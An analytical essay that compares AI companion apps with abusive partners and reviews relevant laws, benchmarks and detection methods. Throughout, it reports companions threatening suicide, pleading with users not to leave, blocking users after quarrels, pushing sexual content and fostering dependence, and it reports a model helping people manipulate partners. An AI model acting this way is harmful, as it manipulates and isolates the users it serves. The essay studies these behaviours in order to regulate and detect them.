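In a couple, the person who sulks is the one who benefits when the other gives in. A companion relationship involves at least three parties: the user, the persona and the company. It may also involve another user who wrote the character and a different business that supplied the language model.

A user wrote the Character.AI persona that threatened suicide, a language model wrote the threat, and the company delivered it. No single one of them did everything an abusive boyfriend does when he makes such a threat.

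This makes it harder for a user to complain to the right party. The woman whose Maoxiang companion kept turning conversations towards sex told it that she didn't like this, and they argued. "But he couldn't change," she told Chen and Hiniker. A husband who says he can't change is usually making an excuse, but a persona may be unable to change for long unless the company alters the model or its instructions. Advice for couples, such as explaining how a remark made you feel, is therefore of limited use.

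Calling the persona an abuser can also draw attention away from the company, which, unlike the persona, can pay damages, answer to regulators and decide to retrain the model.

Still, the division may hardly matter to the user, who sees a single app. When the BIMOBIMO companion blocked its user and she ran out of free messages, she saw the quarrel and the bill on the same screen. That is a good reason to hold the company responsible for the whole experience, whether or not it planned the quarrel.

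Even lawmakers have had trouble deciding who should be responsible. In a Chinese social science journal article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's new rules on human-like AI services for leaving it unclear which businesses they regulate. They propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers.

### Fear and leaving

People often stay with abusive partners because leaving is dangerous or they have nowhere to go. The partner may have a key to the house, control the bank account or threaten to take the children. Several acts in Follingstad and DeHart's survey, such as keeping a wife from medical care or imprisoning her at home, depend on this kind of power.

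An abusive partner may be able to take away a victim's home or income, or wait outside their office after they leave. An AI companion can't do any of this to a user who deletes the app.

A user may still lose a lot by leaving. Suppose a woman has talked to the same companion for two years. She has paid for a subscription until December, and the messages include almost everything she wrote during her mother's last illness. If she deletes the account, she loses the money, the record and a character she loves. None of this puts her in danger, but the losses may be enough to keep her from leaving for months.

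The loss would be greater still for users whose companion imitates someone who has died, because deleting it might feel like a second bereavement. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) describes Chinese users who had modelled personas on dead relatives or partners and trained them over years to speak in the person's voice.

A company can reduce some of these losses. China's rules require providers to let users copy and delete their chat records, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. A copy would preserve the woman's memories of her mother's illness, but would not let her keep talking to the same character.

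Leaving a companion is easier than leaving a partner, but staying away may be harder in one respect. A former partner may have moved on, and friends are likely to notice if someone returns to an abusive partner. A user can reinstall an app without anyone knowing, and the companion will probably respond warmly. The Kindroid user in Chen and Hiniker's study who decided to leave was soon thinking, "oh god, I need to get back on Kindroid."

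The two situations therefore call for different help. Someone leaving a violent partner may need a refuge, a lawyer and a safe way to collect their belongings, while someone leaving an AI companion is more likely to need a refund, a copy of their messages and company on the first few evenings without it.

### What the comparison understates

A controlling husband has to sleep and probably goes to work, and his wife can call her sister while he is out. An AI companion is available during all those hours, and on some apps it can start a conversation by sending a notification.

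California has passed a law that addresses this, though only for children. From July 2027, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies must by default limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and switch off notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. A boyfriend doesn't need such legal limits, because ordinary life already restricts how available he is.

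Companions can also keep a far more exact record than a partner can. A husband may remember that his wife once had a breakdown, but an app can store every word she wrote about it. The Replika user in Chen and Hiniker's study said of her companion that the more time they spent together, "the more she learned from me", and that this made the companion more endearing.

Abusive partners sometimes use old confidences against the person who shared them. Chen and Hiniker report no case of an AI companion doing this, and the participants they quote on memory mostly liked being remembered. The more realistic risks are that a system could use its record of what comforts someone to keep them talking, and that the company could lose the record, share it or train on it.

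The new laws deal with part of this risk. In California, companies must turn off a companion's long-term memory for children by default, unless the child is 16 or over and the company has added safeguards. The law also bans the sale of children's personal information. Under China's rules, providers need clear consent to give anyone's chat data to third parties, unless another law allows it, and separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information.

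An abusive partner learns by trial and error what makes one person stay, whereas a company can compare replies across thousands of users and keep the one that works best on average. A wife may shrug off a guilt-inducing remark that her husband is trying for the first time, but an app's user may receive a message the company chose because it had already worked on many others.

Scale also makes rare harms matter more. If a behaviour seriously hurt one user in 10,000, most people who tried the companion would think it harmless from their own experience. On an app with five million users, it would still seriously hurt 500 people.

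Chen and Hiniker also worry that young adults may learn from companions what a relationship should be like. If their first partner is a companion that declares love within days and then refuses to let them go, they may come to expect this from people. The study did not follow participants into later relationships, so this is only a possibility. But a popular companion could teach these expectations to millions of users, far more people than an abusive boyfriend dates.

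### The objection to the word "abuse"

A survivor of an abusive relationship may reasonably object to the comparison. She may have hidden money for months before she could leave, then moved to a town where she knew nobody. Calling a chatbot message such as "You're leaving already?" abuse may make what she endured sound trivial.

Follingstad and DeHart's study gives this objection some support. Psychologists agreed most readily that acts such as making a woman eat from a bowl on the floor and forcing her into prostitution were abusive, and they considered a single occurrence severe abuse. These acts closely matched those that Amnesty International classes as torture. Companions have encouraged suicidal users, which may be just as grave, but no companion has held someone captive in this way.

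Calling clingy notifications "abuse" could also make it harder for survivors to persuade people that abuse without bruises is serious, which they already struggle to do. If the word covers both, a friend or police officer who hears it may assume that the problem is minor.

However, psychological abuse has never been limited to terror. O'Leary's rule covers a partner who repeatedly belittles someone or gives them the silent treatment, even if the victim is free to leave. A definition that required physical danger would exclude every AI companion, but it would also exclude many victims of human partners.

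A familiar word like "abuse" may also help people recognise what is happening to them. Follingstad and DeHart note that victims sometimes have difficulty labelling behaviour as abusive, and a user who mistakes a companion's jealousy for devotion may have the same difficulty. Some users and parents have chosen the word themselves, and it would be odd to tell them not to use it.

The objection is strongest against calling a companion an abuser or its user a victim of abuse, because both terms suggest a culpable person and, to many people, a dangerous home. The objection is weaker against comparing particular acts. Someone can say that a companion's message uses guilt the way some abusive partners do without implying that the user is in as much danger as a battered wife.

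Chen and Hiniker mostly compare acts, though they also write that a companion that threatens suicide needs safeguards to stop it "from abusing its user". Their own term, "relationship-based deceptive pattern", is less vivid but fits most cases better, and it doesn't draw on survivors' experience.

### Coercive control in English law

The law also treats abusive partners and companion companies differently. In England and Wales, controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship has been a crime since December 2015, under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

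The offence has four main elements. One person must repeatedly or continuously behave in a controlling or coercive way towards another. The two must be personally connected, for example as present or former partners or as relatives. The behaviour must have a serious effect on the victim, and the offender must know, or ought to know, that it will.

An effect is serious if the victim fears on at least two occasions that the offender will use violence, or suffers alarm or distress that substantially disrupts their daily life. The second test does not require a threat of violence, so repeated insults, silence or interference with friendships can be enough.

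A companion's user might well suffer that kind of distress, but the prosecution would still fail, because the offence requires a personal connection between two people. A companion imitates that connection, but its persona is not a person in law, and the company behind it can't be a user's romantic partner.

The offence's knowledge requirement would transfer easily, though. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the offender wanted to cause harm, only that they knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have a serious effect. A similar rule for companies would depend on what the company's tests and complaints had revealed and what a careful company would have checked, not on what a language model intends.

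### Companion laws in the United States

California and New York regulate the company rather than the relationship. California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law requires companies to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it human, and to have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

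StateScoop reported that the bill, as introduced, would have required companies to avoid addictive tricks and unpredictable rewards. The final version, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no such rule and does not mention insults, jealousy, withdrawal of affection or pressure to stay.

The law may still cover the clearest threat in Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion's threat to kill itself. The required protocol must prevent a companion from producing suicide content "to the user", and that wording seems broad enough to include such a threat. But the legislators were probably thinking of users at risk of suicide, so a court might read it more narrowly.

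New York's law, S3008C, has been in force since November 2025. Just Security says the law focuses on detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer. These duties are meant for users who are in distress or confused about what the companion is, so the law doesn't directly address any of the four patterns.

California's second law is much closer to them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which Adam's parents are suing, supported it. The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18.

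Companies will have to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of a long list of things to a child. Several resemble restriction, such as discouraging the child from taking breaks, telling an appropriate adult about a health or safety concern, or letting parents know how much the child uses the companion. The list doesn't include discouraging a child from seeing friends, which is the most typical form of restriction between partners.

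Withholding appears only where money is involved, since a companion must not present a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. The rule would cover a companion that asked for payment before making up after a quarrel. It might not cover the BIMOBIMO case, in which, as far as we know, the companion started the argument but the charge came from the app's message limit.

The list does not name insults or threats, but companies must assess and reduce the risk of severe psychological harm, and that duty could cover both. A ban on companions claiming to be conscious or to have emotions would also prevent many pleas and threats, because it is hard to beg a child to stay without claiming to feel something.

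Much of California's list for children concerns affection, which the four patterns leave out. A companion must not express romantic interest in a child, flatter them excessively, claim a special understanding of them or encourage them to rely on it for emotional support. But the list covers insults and isolation from friends less fully than the four patterns do.

All sixteen people in Chen and Hiniker's study were adults during the relationships they described, so the law would not have protected them. But a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the main protections for children to everyone, so some adults may benefit indirectly.

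Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's protections for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so there may be a six-month gap before the new duties replace the old ones.

According to Just Security, laws that take effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027 restrict certain manipulative tactics towards minors, including messages that simulate abandonment. Such messages resemble the pleading in the farewell study. Adults in those states will not get the same protection.

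### China's rules

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Many of the duties protect adults as well as children. The rules also ban virtual partners and relatives for anyone under 18.

Article 8 bans content that harms users' dignity or mental health through verbal violence, which is close to denigration. It also bans psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. A suicide threat meant to stop someone from leaving could fall under that ban, although the article doesn't specifically mention threats to a user.

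Under Article 19, when a user asks to exit, for example by typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. This rule would prohibit many of the replies in the farewell study if "good night" counts as a request to exit. A provider might argue that the phrase is only a remark and that the user can still close the window.

Another part of Article 8 concerns dependence and isolation, but translations differ on what counts as a violation. Just Security reads it as banning excessive catering that causes emotional dependence or addiction, or that damages real relationships. Latham & Watkins' version joins these elements with "and", and the complete Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) also combines them. If all of them are necessary, a regulator would have to show that a companion had damaged someone's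 relationships, which researchers have found difficult.

Article 10 avoids that difficulty by prohibiting providers from making it a goal of their service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A regulator could look for evidence of such goals in a company's plans and targets without tracing what happened to any user's friendships.

None of the articles clearly covers a companion that sulks or blocks its user. Article 20 requires notice when a company ends a service, not when a persona withdraws from its user.

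The table compares the laws. For the companion laws, it lists only patterns that the text addresses fairly directly.

| Law | In force | Who must comply | Patterns covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive-control offence, England and Wales | December 2015 | Partners, former partners and relatives | All four, if repeated and serious in effect |
| S3008C, New York | November 2025 | Companion companies | None |
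| SB 243, California | 1 January 2026 | Companion companies | Threatening, but only threats of suicide or self-harm |
| Interim Measures, China | 15 July 2026 | Providers and app stores | Denigration; restriction when a user tries to leave; threatening, if it is manipulative |
| Adam's Law, California | Main duties from 1 July 2027 | Companion companies, for users under 18 | Parts of restriction; withholding when tied to payment |

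China's fines are small for a large company. They reach 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) for serious violations or a refusal to correct them, and 200,000 yuan if a violation harms someone's life or health. The power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat, and large companies acted before regulators had to use it. Doubao and Qwen, the country's two biggest AI apps, gave only about ten days' notice that they would close their services for user-made personas.

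Just Security reports that some parents were relieved and some users mourned companions they had talked to for years. Many smaller apps carried on. The rules led the largest companies to end relationships that some users wanted to keep, which no law on coercive control would do.

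## Can the four patterns serve as a checklist?

The four patterns can help someone decide which of a companion's messages need a closer look, but they can't yet show that a product is harmful. Nobody appears to have tested them on companions, and they leave out affection and the company's incentives. If a behaviour is rare, even a detector that seldom made mistakes would raise many more false alarms than correct ones.

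A checklist has to do more than a typology. Two people working separately should tick the same boxes for the same conversation, so the items must describe things they can see in it. The checklist also needs a rule for how often a behaviour must recur, and it should rarely flag a harmless conversation. Users of companions that score badly should also turn out to be worse off than users of companions that score well.

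Murphy and Hoover's questionnaire meets these standards fairly well for couples, but it asks people about their own relationships. Someone checking an AI companion usually has only a transcript or a test account.

### A draft checklist

The table turns each pattern into a behaviour that an observer could look for. The last two rows are additions to the four patterns.

| Pattern | What to look for | Innocent look-alike | Where to look |
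|---|---|---|---|
| Denigration | The companion insults the user or dismisses their judgement | A sarcastic character the user asked for, or honest criticism of an essay | Messages |
| Withholding | The companion turns cold or blocks the user after a disagreement, then warms up when the user gives in or pays | A message limit stated in advance, a safety filter or a technical fault | Messages, and product features such as blocks and paywalls |
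| Threatening | The companion warns that it will harm itself or someone else if the user leaves or disobeys | A villain's threat in a story the user is writing | Messages |
| Restriction | The companion objects when the user sees other people, or refuses to let them go | Advice to stay away from a violent ex-partner, or a reminder to study that the user requested | Messages and notifications |
| *Addition:* affection | The companion escalates intimacy faster than the user does, says that only it understands them, or keeps saying that it needs them | Comfort after a bad day, or a romance the user started | Messages over many sessions, and features such as unprompted greetings |
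| *Addition:* company incentives | The company keeps whichever version holds users longest, without checking whether they can stop or still see friends | Counting return visits to find out whether a repair worked | Company metrics and test records |

Denigration and threats are the easiest to observe, because a single message can contain the whole act. Restriction usually takes at least two messages, one in which the user mentions a friend and another in which the companion reproaches them for it. Identifying withholding requires reading a longer stretch of conversation, because coldness fits the pattern only if it follows a disagreement and ends when the user gives in.

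Role-play can imitate all four patterns. A woman writing a thriller may want her companion to threaten her character, and a transcript of that scene could look alarming. But role-play should excuse only what the user asked for. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide had chosen a character that someone else wrote, from a book she didn't know, so she had not asked for the threats.

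An observer can check whether a companion is only playing a part by having the user step out of the story and object. If it is, it should stop when the user says, "I mean it, I don't like this." If it apologises and then carries on, the behaviour belongs on the checklist, regardless of who wrote the character.

The affection row is the hardest to word. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship, marks companions down for fostering dependence and for over-promising, such as saying "I'll always be here." It also marks them down for cold, bureaucratic refusals, so a company couldn't get a good score just by making its companion distant. But a promise to be there later can be harmless, so the test in this row is whether the companion escalates or keeps pleading.

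### Existing instruments

Researchers have built several instruments that overlap with this checklist, though each measures something slightly different.

The taxonomy that Nguyen and colleagues applied to Character.AI and Replika conversations codes the user's behaviour, not the companion's. It has a code for users who say they no longer need to talk to their friends, but none for a companion that tells users they don't need to. A companion may treat a dependent user well, or be cruel to a user who laughs it off and closes the app. The taxonomy can therefore help find people who may need support, and a checklist of the four patterns would help find products that need changing.

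*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) takes some of its 13 labels from the theory of coercive control, which concerns how one partner comes to dominate another's life. The labels include isolation, emotional manipulation and relationship exclusivity. But the manipulator in the paper's test is a human who asks a chatbot for help, for example to keep someone "emotionally hooked" through repeated messages. Half of the 110 prompts are requests like this, and the other half come from people who may be targets of manipulation and want advice.

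In tests, Llama 3.2 running on a local computer gave harmful help in 69% of the manipulators' cases and 2% of the targets'. A general instruction to be safe lowered the manipulators' figure only to 60%. A filter designed for relationship manipulation lowered it to zero. That result is less impressive than it sounds because the filter blocked replies using scores from the same AI judge that graded the results, but a second judge also found no harmful help after filtering.

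*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) comes closer to what a checklist for companions needs, because it scores how a chatbot replies to someone who is becoming attached to it. It derives 31 kinds of user behaviour, such as giving the chatbot a name or preferring it to people, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. Language models wrote 368 test messages based on these behaviours, and an AI judge scored each reply on ten labels. Four labels describe ways of reinforcing companionship, four describe ways of keeping a boundary, and two are neutral.

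One of the reinforcing labels is isolation, which means presenting the chatbot as better than human company. It was the rarest of the four in the replies of all the models tested (Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4 Sonnet). That is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about jealous companions. None of the 31 behaviours involves saying goodbye or going out with someone else, which is when the companions in Chen and Hiniker's study became possessive. The models were also ordinary assistants without a romantic persona.

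*CoMPASS*, a newer benchmark by Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026), follows whole conversations. One language model played four users, including a recently widowed man of 58 and a married lawyer of 41. Each conversation began with an ordinary request. The user then became more attached, more dependent or more inclined to treat the chatbot as a person in some conversations, but not in others. The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to twelve exchanges with eight general-purpose models, and scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals. One signal is whether the chatbot accepts being a substitute for human relationships. Another is whether it expresses emotion that the user did not invite, including distress when a session ends.

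The table compares the four instruments. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.8 as good and about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

| Instrument | What it scores | Items | Agreement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy | Users' reliance and harm to users | 14 behaviours and 35 harms | Median alpha 0.73 for behaviours and 0.78 for harms | Automatic detectors worked for 12 of the 14 behaviours |
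| Tan and colleagues' codebook | Help for people who manipulate others, or who fear manipulation | 13 labels, 110 prompts | Alpha 0.49 for harmful help, 0.59 for protective advice, 0.90 for refusal | Llama 3.2 helped manipulators in 69% of cases |
| INTIMA | Single replies to attached or vulnerable users | 10 labels, 368 prompts | None to report, since there was one AI judge | All four models reinforced companionship more than they kept boundaries |
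| CoMPASS | Replies to users who become more attached | 7 signals, 800 conversations | Rank correlation between two AI judges 0.80 overall, but 0.47 on average within a model | By the main judge's scores, six of eight models became more reinforcing when users escalated in every way |

The three instruments that score a chatbot's replies have no specific label for insulting the user or giving them the silent treatment. The four patterns would add labels for these behaviors, though they omit most of what INTIMA and CoMPASS measure.

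Singh and colleagues also found that models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies. They suggest that a company's choices, such as how it trains a model after the initial stage, matter more than the model's size. The evidence is limited because they tested only two models from each of four companies. The finding is still a reason to include the company in the checklist, since a fault in one model may also appear in the company's other models.

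### Would raters agree?

The figures in the table suggest that people agree more about explicit acts than about a message's purpose. In Tan and colleagues' check, three people labelled 60 replies and almost always agreed on whether the chatbot had refused, but they agreed much less on whether its advice would help someone manipulate a partner. A suggestion to text every evening could be kind or controlling, depending on who asked and why.

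If the same holds for the four patterns, raters should agree about insults and suicide threats, and disagree more about withholding and the gentler kinds of restriction. Two raters might both notice that a companion's replies became short after a quarrel, but one might see punishment while the other might think there was little left to discuss. Raters in the study of replies to goodbyes agreed almost perfectly, which shows that careful definitions can help, but they only had to sort one kind of reply.

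Using AI judges instead of people makes a checklist cheaper, but the judges can still disagree. The two judges in CoMPASS ranked the eight models in the same order, yet they reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons between escalating and ordinary conversations. Singh and colleagues attribute this to how the judges used the bottom of the scale.

Suppose one AI judge gives 0 to a businesslike reply and 1 to a friendly one, while another gives both 1. The first judge's scores will show that the chatbot changed as the user became attached, and the second's will show no change. Both judges could still rate another company's chatbot as far worse. So for now, AI judges are safer for comparing products than for deciding whether a particular product has crossed a line.

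### What automatic detectors can find

A company with millions of users can't have people read every conversation, so a checklist for everyday use would need automatic detectors. Nguyen and colleagues built one for each of their 14 behaviours. They gave three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, a definition of the behaviour and up to five messages on either side of the message being checked. In some runs they added seven worked examples.

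The main measure of each detector was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the detector finds). A detector was satisfactory if its F1 score for the behaviour was at least 0.70 and its average F1 score for presence and absence was at least 0.80. Twelve behaviours had at least one satisfactory detector. The best detector for exclusivity claims, in which users treat the AI as uniquely able to meet their needs, scored 0.957. The lowest score among the twelve behaviours' best detectors was 0.700, for treating the AI as a genuine companion, perhaps because affection for a chatbot looks much like ordinary friendliness.

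The two failures were in detecting compulsive return and not needing to talk to other people. No version of the detectors found a true case of either. These are two of the clearest signs of dependence, so they would have been the most useful to detect.

One reason is that the material contained only one case of compulsive return and five of not needing others. The researchers never showed a model examples from the user it was judging, so for compulsive return they had no real example to show. Human coders also found compulsive return difficult, with an alpha of 0.53, the lowest the team could calculate for any code.

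A transcript may be the wrong place to look for compulsive return. Someone who deletes an app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday may never mention it, but the company's records will show it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using records of use over time, along with users' own reports, for both compulsive use and the loss of human relationships. Isolation may also be hard to find in transcripts. It was one of the 35 harms on their list, but the coders confirmed no case of it, so nobody knows how well they would have agreed on it.

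### The base-rate problem

A detector can do well in a test and still be wrong about most of the messages it flags in ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues tested their detector on sets in which one message in five was a true case, but in the full collection only 16 of 12,726 user messages contained exclusivity claims.

Suppose a detector caught 95% of true cases and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages. It would catch about 15 of the 16 exclusivity claims, but it would also flag about 127 of the other 12,710 messages. Only about 11% of its 142 flags would be correct. In a test set where a fifth of the messages were true cases, about 96% of its flags would be correct.

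The assumed false-alarm rate of 1% is plausible. The best detector for exclusivity claims made no false alarms in testing, but the five test sets together contained at most about 320 messages without such claims. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 1% could still make no false alarms on that many messages. For at least half of its flags to be correct in the full collection, the detector would have to flag no more than about one in 840 of the messages without exclusivity claims.

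The next table applies the same assumed error rates to two behaviours by companions from earlier studies.

| What the detector checks | True cases | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,726 user messages, for exclusivity claims | 16 | 15 | 127 | 11% |
| 35,390 Replika excerpts, for verbal abuse | 658 | 625 | 347 | 64% |
| 1,000 replies to goodbyes on five apps, for manipulation | 374 | 355 | 6 | 98% |

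The detector is equally good in all three rows, but its flags are more reliable in the last row because manipulation is common at that moment. Users chose which Replika excerpts to post, so the 64% figure is probably too high for ordinary use.

This suggests testing companions in situations where one or more of the patterns are most likely to appear, instead of scanning everything they write. A tester could pose as a user who says goodbye, mentions a night out with friends, disagrees and declines to buy something, thirty times each. This method would also keep strangers and software out of real users' private conversations.

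### Mistaking a victim for a manipulator

A larger test set wouldn't remove the causes of some false alarms. Tan and colleagues tried their filter without telling it whether a manipulator or a possible victim was asking. It blocked 38 replies to manipulators, but also one to a person who asked whether it was manipulative for a chat partner to say that no one else understood them. The chatbot had correctly explained that this was isolating language, but the judge labeled the explanation as exclusivity, so the filter blocked it.

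A detector for the four patterns could easily flag helpful replies. If a user asks her AI companion whether her husband's threats are normal, a useful answer will discuss threats. A detector that looked only for threatening words would flag that answer, and a company that blocked everything flagged would leave her without advice. The detector has to identify who is making the threats, which usually requires the messages before and after.

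How much harm such a mistake does depends on what the company does next. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one. If a user keeps handing decisions to the companion, the companion might ask what they think before giving its own view. This would do little harm if the detector was wrong, whereas locking the user out of a relationship they find supportive could do a great deal.

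They also warn that companies could use records of users' dependence to increase engagement. Knowing which users find it hardest to leave would be useful for marketing. A product checklist avoids some of this danger because it needs to record only what the companion did, not how each user felt.

### How often is too often?

O'Leary's rule requires the behaviour to recur, but that could mean twice a month or every night. A fixed number of flags wouldn't work, because some people use companions much more than others.

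At the assumed 1% false-alarm rate, a user who sends 100 innocent messages has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag if the mistakes are independent. Requiring three flags lowers the chance to about 8%. But someone who sends 1,000 innocent messages can expect about ten false flags and will almost certainly reach three, so a heavy user would look dependent merely for writing a lot. In practice the mistakes won't be independent, since a user whose sarcasm triggers a false flag once will probably trigger another.

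A better measure is how often the companion misbehaves when it has the opportunity. If a user says good night thirty times in a month and the companion begs them to stay on twelve of those nights, the rate is 40%, no matter how much they talked in between. A tester can calculate this rate for several companions and compare them.

The threshold should also depend on how serious the behaviour is. One insulting remark may be a slip, so an observer might reasonably wait for more, but a company should investigate the first suicide threat. This departs from O'Leary's rule for defining when a partner is abusive, because the checklist is for deciding when someone should investigate.

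Testers also have to allow for how a companion changes as it learns more about the user. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) staged conversations in which simulated users made equally personal remarks, some after discussing private fears for a while and others without that history. The researchers scored the replies using INTIMA and two other benchmarks. The same model could respond differently to equally personal remarks, especially in whether it accepted or challenged the user's view.

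The difference depended on how much the user had already confided, and it often lasted for several turns after the conversation returned to small talk. A test that starts fresh each time, as INTIMA and the study of goodbyes did, could miss how a companion treats someone who has been confiding in it for weeks. Testers could begin half of their trials with a long, personal conversation and compare the results with the other half.

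### The link to harm

For couples, higher scores on the questionnaire are associated with signs of harm. Bonechi and Tani cite a study of married couples in which people who reported more abuse by their partner also reported more depression (a correlation of .45) and less satisfaction with the marriage (−.42). These correlations don't prove that the abuse caused the depression, but a checklist would be of little use if its scores were unrelated to how people were doing.

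No comparable figure exists for companions. INTIMA and CoMPASS measure what chatbots write, not how it affects users. Singh and colleagues reply that their test covers extreme situations, such as a user who is cut off from other people and relies on the chatbot almost completely. They argue that a chatbot shouldn't encourage this, whatever researchers conclude about companions in general. This is a reasonable basis for a safety rule, but it doesn't show whether the harm a companion does is proportional to its score.

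Nguyen and colleagues looked for harm and found that no single behaviour consistently went with it. The links they do report partly reflect how they defined their categories. Emotional dependence on the AI is one of their 14 behaviours, dependency is one of their 35 harms, and the two appeared together eleven times. A user who keeps turning to a companion for comfort can easily receive both labels for the same habit.

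To test the four patterns, researchers would have to score companions first and then follow their users. They might rate twenty apps on how often each one insults, threatens, restricts or withholds when given the opportunity, then ask new users every few weeks how often they had seen friends and whether they had tried to cut down on using the app. If users of the worst-scoring apps fared no worse, the checklist would identify unpleasant products but not isolating ones. Because users choose their own apps, researchers would also need to record how lonely each person was at the start.
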